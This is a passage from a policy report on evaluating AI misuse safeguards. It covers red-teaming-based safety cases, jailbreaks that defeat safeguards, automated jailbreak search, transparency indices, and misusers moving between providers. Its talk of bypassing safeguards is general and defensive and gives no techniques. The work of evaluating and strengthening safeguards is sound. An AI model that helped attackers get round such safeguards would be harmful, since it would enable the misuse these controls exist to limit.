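The assumption of a fixed number of attempts is doubtful because a capable model may tempt people who would never have tried without it. The independence assumption fails as soon as someone publishes a jailbreak that works for everyone. To deal with this, Clymer and colleagues continue red-teaming after release and require the developer to fix a dangerous weakness within a month or restrict access. In their example simulation, a jailbreak that defeats all the safeguards takes three months to push the risk above the limit, because attackers still have a lot of work to do. A month is too long where a few answers are enough to cause serious harm or the harm follows quickly, and they say the argument is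 hard to make in such cases.

Automation could also make the red team's hours a misleading estimate of the time an attacker would need. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a group, apparently linked to Russian intelligence, whose AI agents rebuilt its malware whenever a security product detected it. An attacker who automated the search for jailbreaks in the same way would spend far less of their own time than a human tester. The safety case lets the red team use other AI models, but this accounts for automation only if the testers' tools are as good as the attackers'.

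Despite these problems, the method gives anyone judging a provider's claims specific numbers to question. If a provider says its safeguards add 60 days to an attempt, an independent red team can try to do it faster, whereas a claim that the safeguards are "robust" could mean almost anything. But the developer could also be too cautious at every step and produce an alarming estimate that nobody acts on, a danger Clymer and colleagues compare to crying wolf.

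### Guidance on testing safeguards

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February 2025, gives a more general procedure. A developer states what its safeguards must achieve, describes them, gathers evidence, plans regular reassessment, and decides whether all this is enough. The institute suggests deriving the requirements from the usage policy. For example, "users are not allowed to carry out cyberattacks" becomes "safeguards must prevent users from carrying out cyberattacks". Unlike the first version, the second can be tested, though most providers could not claim to meet it.

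The institute also wants outsiders to gather or check the evidence, and sees value in publishing the justification with sensitive details removed. Its procedure covers access controls, such as bans, as well as controls that stop harmful answers. However, the procedure sets no pass mark, and the developer makes the final decision about its own product.

*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, by the research organisation GovAI, finds that there is still no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work. Current evaluations mostly test the model and the safeguards attached to it, and leave out parts of the system such as access controls and monitoring after release. GovAI recommends reporting results for each way a provider offers a model, since the same model may have different safeguards for different customers. A test of a consumer chatbot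 shows little about how well safeguards work for an API customer whose text the provider doesn't keep.

### What providers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 questions about what they make public. The average score fell from 58 the year before to 41, though the questions had become stricter and only nine were unchanged. Five of the 100 questions were about usage policies: who may use the model, what they may use it for, how the company enforces the rules, how often it does so, and how the rules differ between regions.

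The index gives credit for disclosure, whether or not the controls work. Every company got credit for the questions about permitted users and uses, but only Anthropic got credit for all five questions. OpenAI got credit for three, as did xAI, which tied for the lowest score overall. Anthropic got full marks even though the ban totals it publishes don't show how much misuse it misses.

Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI disclosed tests of how well their mitigations worked, and no company gave outsiders enough information to repeat those tests. The index's question about mitigations covered only changes made to the model in training, so even a good answer gave no information about bans or account monitoring. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) included questions on whether a company gives reasons for enforcement and whether users can appeal, but the index has since dropped both.

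Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) reviewed more than 150 documents about 13 providers. It found moderate progress in reporting incidents and policy violations among the leading companies and limited progress among the rest. Providers report child sexual abuse material, but the prevalence of other misuse "remains unknown". A partial exception is Anthropic's estimate that 0.002% of sampled conversations included requests that broke its election rules. Similar estimates for fraud and malware, repeated every six months with the same method, would be much more useful than more totals of bans.

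In a March 2022 post, OpenAI said it was "actively exploring opportunities to share statistics on safety incidents this year". There is no clear evidence that it did. It has since published the share of sampled prompts that fell into several harmful categories, counts of child-safety reports and government requests, and many case studies, but these don't show how often customers misused its models or how often it caught them. In the same post, OpenAI admitted that measuring the social impact of its API was very difficult, and that its internal studies had often raised more questions than they answered. That difficulty is a better reason to publish estimates with error ranges than to publish none.

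*Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (2024) proposed that developers issue regular reports like the ones social media platforms publish on takedowns and policy enforcement. A common format would help readers compare companies, provided it included audits of unflagged traffic as well as counts of enforcement actions.

### Displacement to other models

Even a perfect measure of misuse on one platform would not show whether total misuse had fallen. If a provider bans 100 spammers and 70 of them carry on just as effectively with another provider's model or a downloaded one, the provider will count 100 fewer spammers on its platform, but only 30 will have stopped.

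Misusers use several models, but not always because one model's controls displaced them to another. The Chinese dating studio combined several companies' models, as a business might use several suppliers. The covert virology platform is better evidence of displacement, because its operator used a competitor's model when Claude would refuse. But that operator returned to Claude after being banned, as did the people behind the campaign that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba. Apparently they didn't consider the alternatives equally good, although the campaign was meant to copy Claude and so needed access to it.

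Two providers could measure part of the displacement by securely matching the payment details or devices behind their bans to see how many people opened an account with one soon after losing an account with the other. They would miss anyone who switched to a downloaded model, because nobody keeps a central record of its use. Tools for misuse also spread independently of any account. Anthropic notes that publicly available software such as PentAGI now gives anyone who downloads it much of the automation that a suspected state-sponsored group had built around Claude in 2025.

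Displacement also complicates the safety case. Clymer and colleagues compare the risk with a provider's model to the risk without it. If a competitor already offers an equally capable model with weak safeguards, a new model will seem to add almost no risk even if its own controls are poor, because attackers gain little from it. Several careless providers could each use this argument, even though tightening the controls at all of them would meaningfully reduce the risk. A regulator should therefore also ask how much risk would remain if every provider adopted the same controls.

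Controls can still be useful when misusers can go elsewhere, because moving takes effort. Some people will give up, and others will end up with a weaker model or have to learn to run one themselves. Delay can be enough when the misuse has a deadline. A propagandist who needs three weeks to rebuild an operation will miss an election that is two weeks away. For a group planning a theft with no deadline, the same delay may matter only if the provider warns the intended victims in the meantime.
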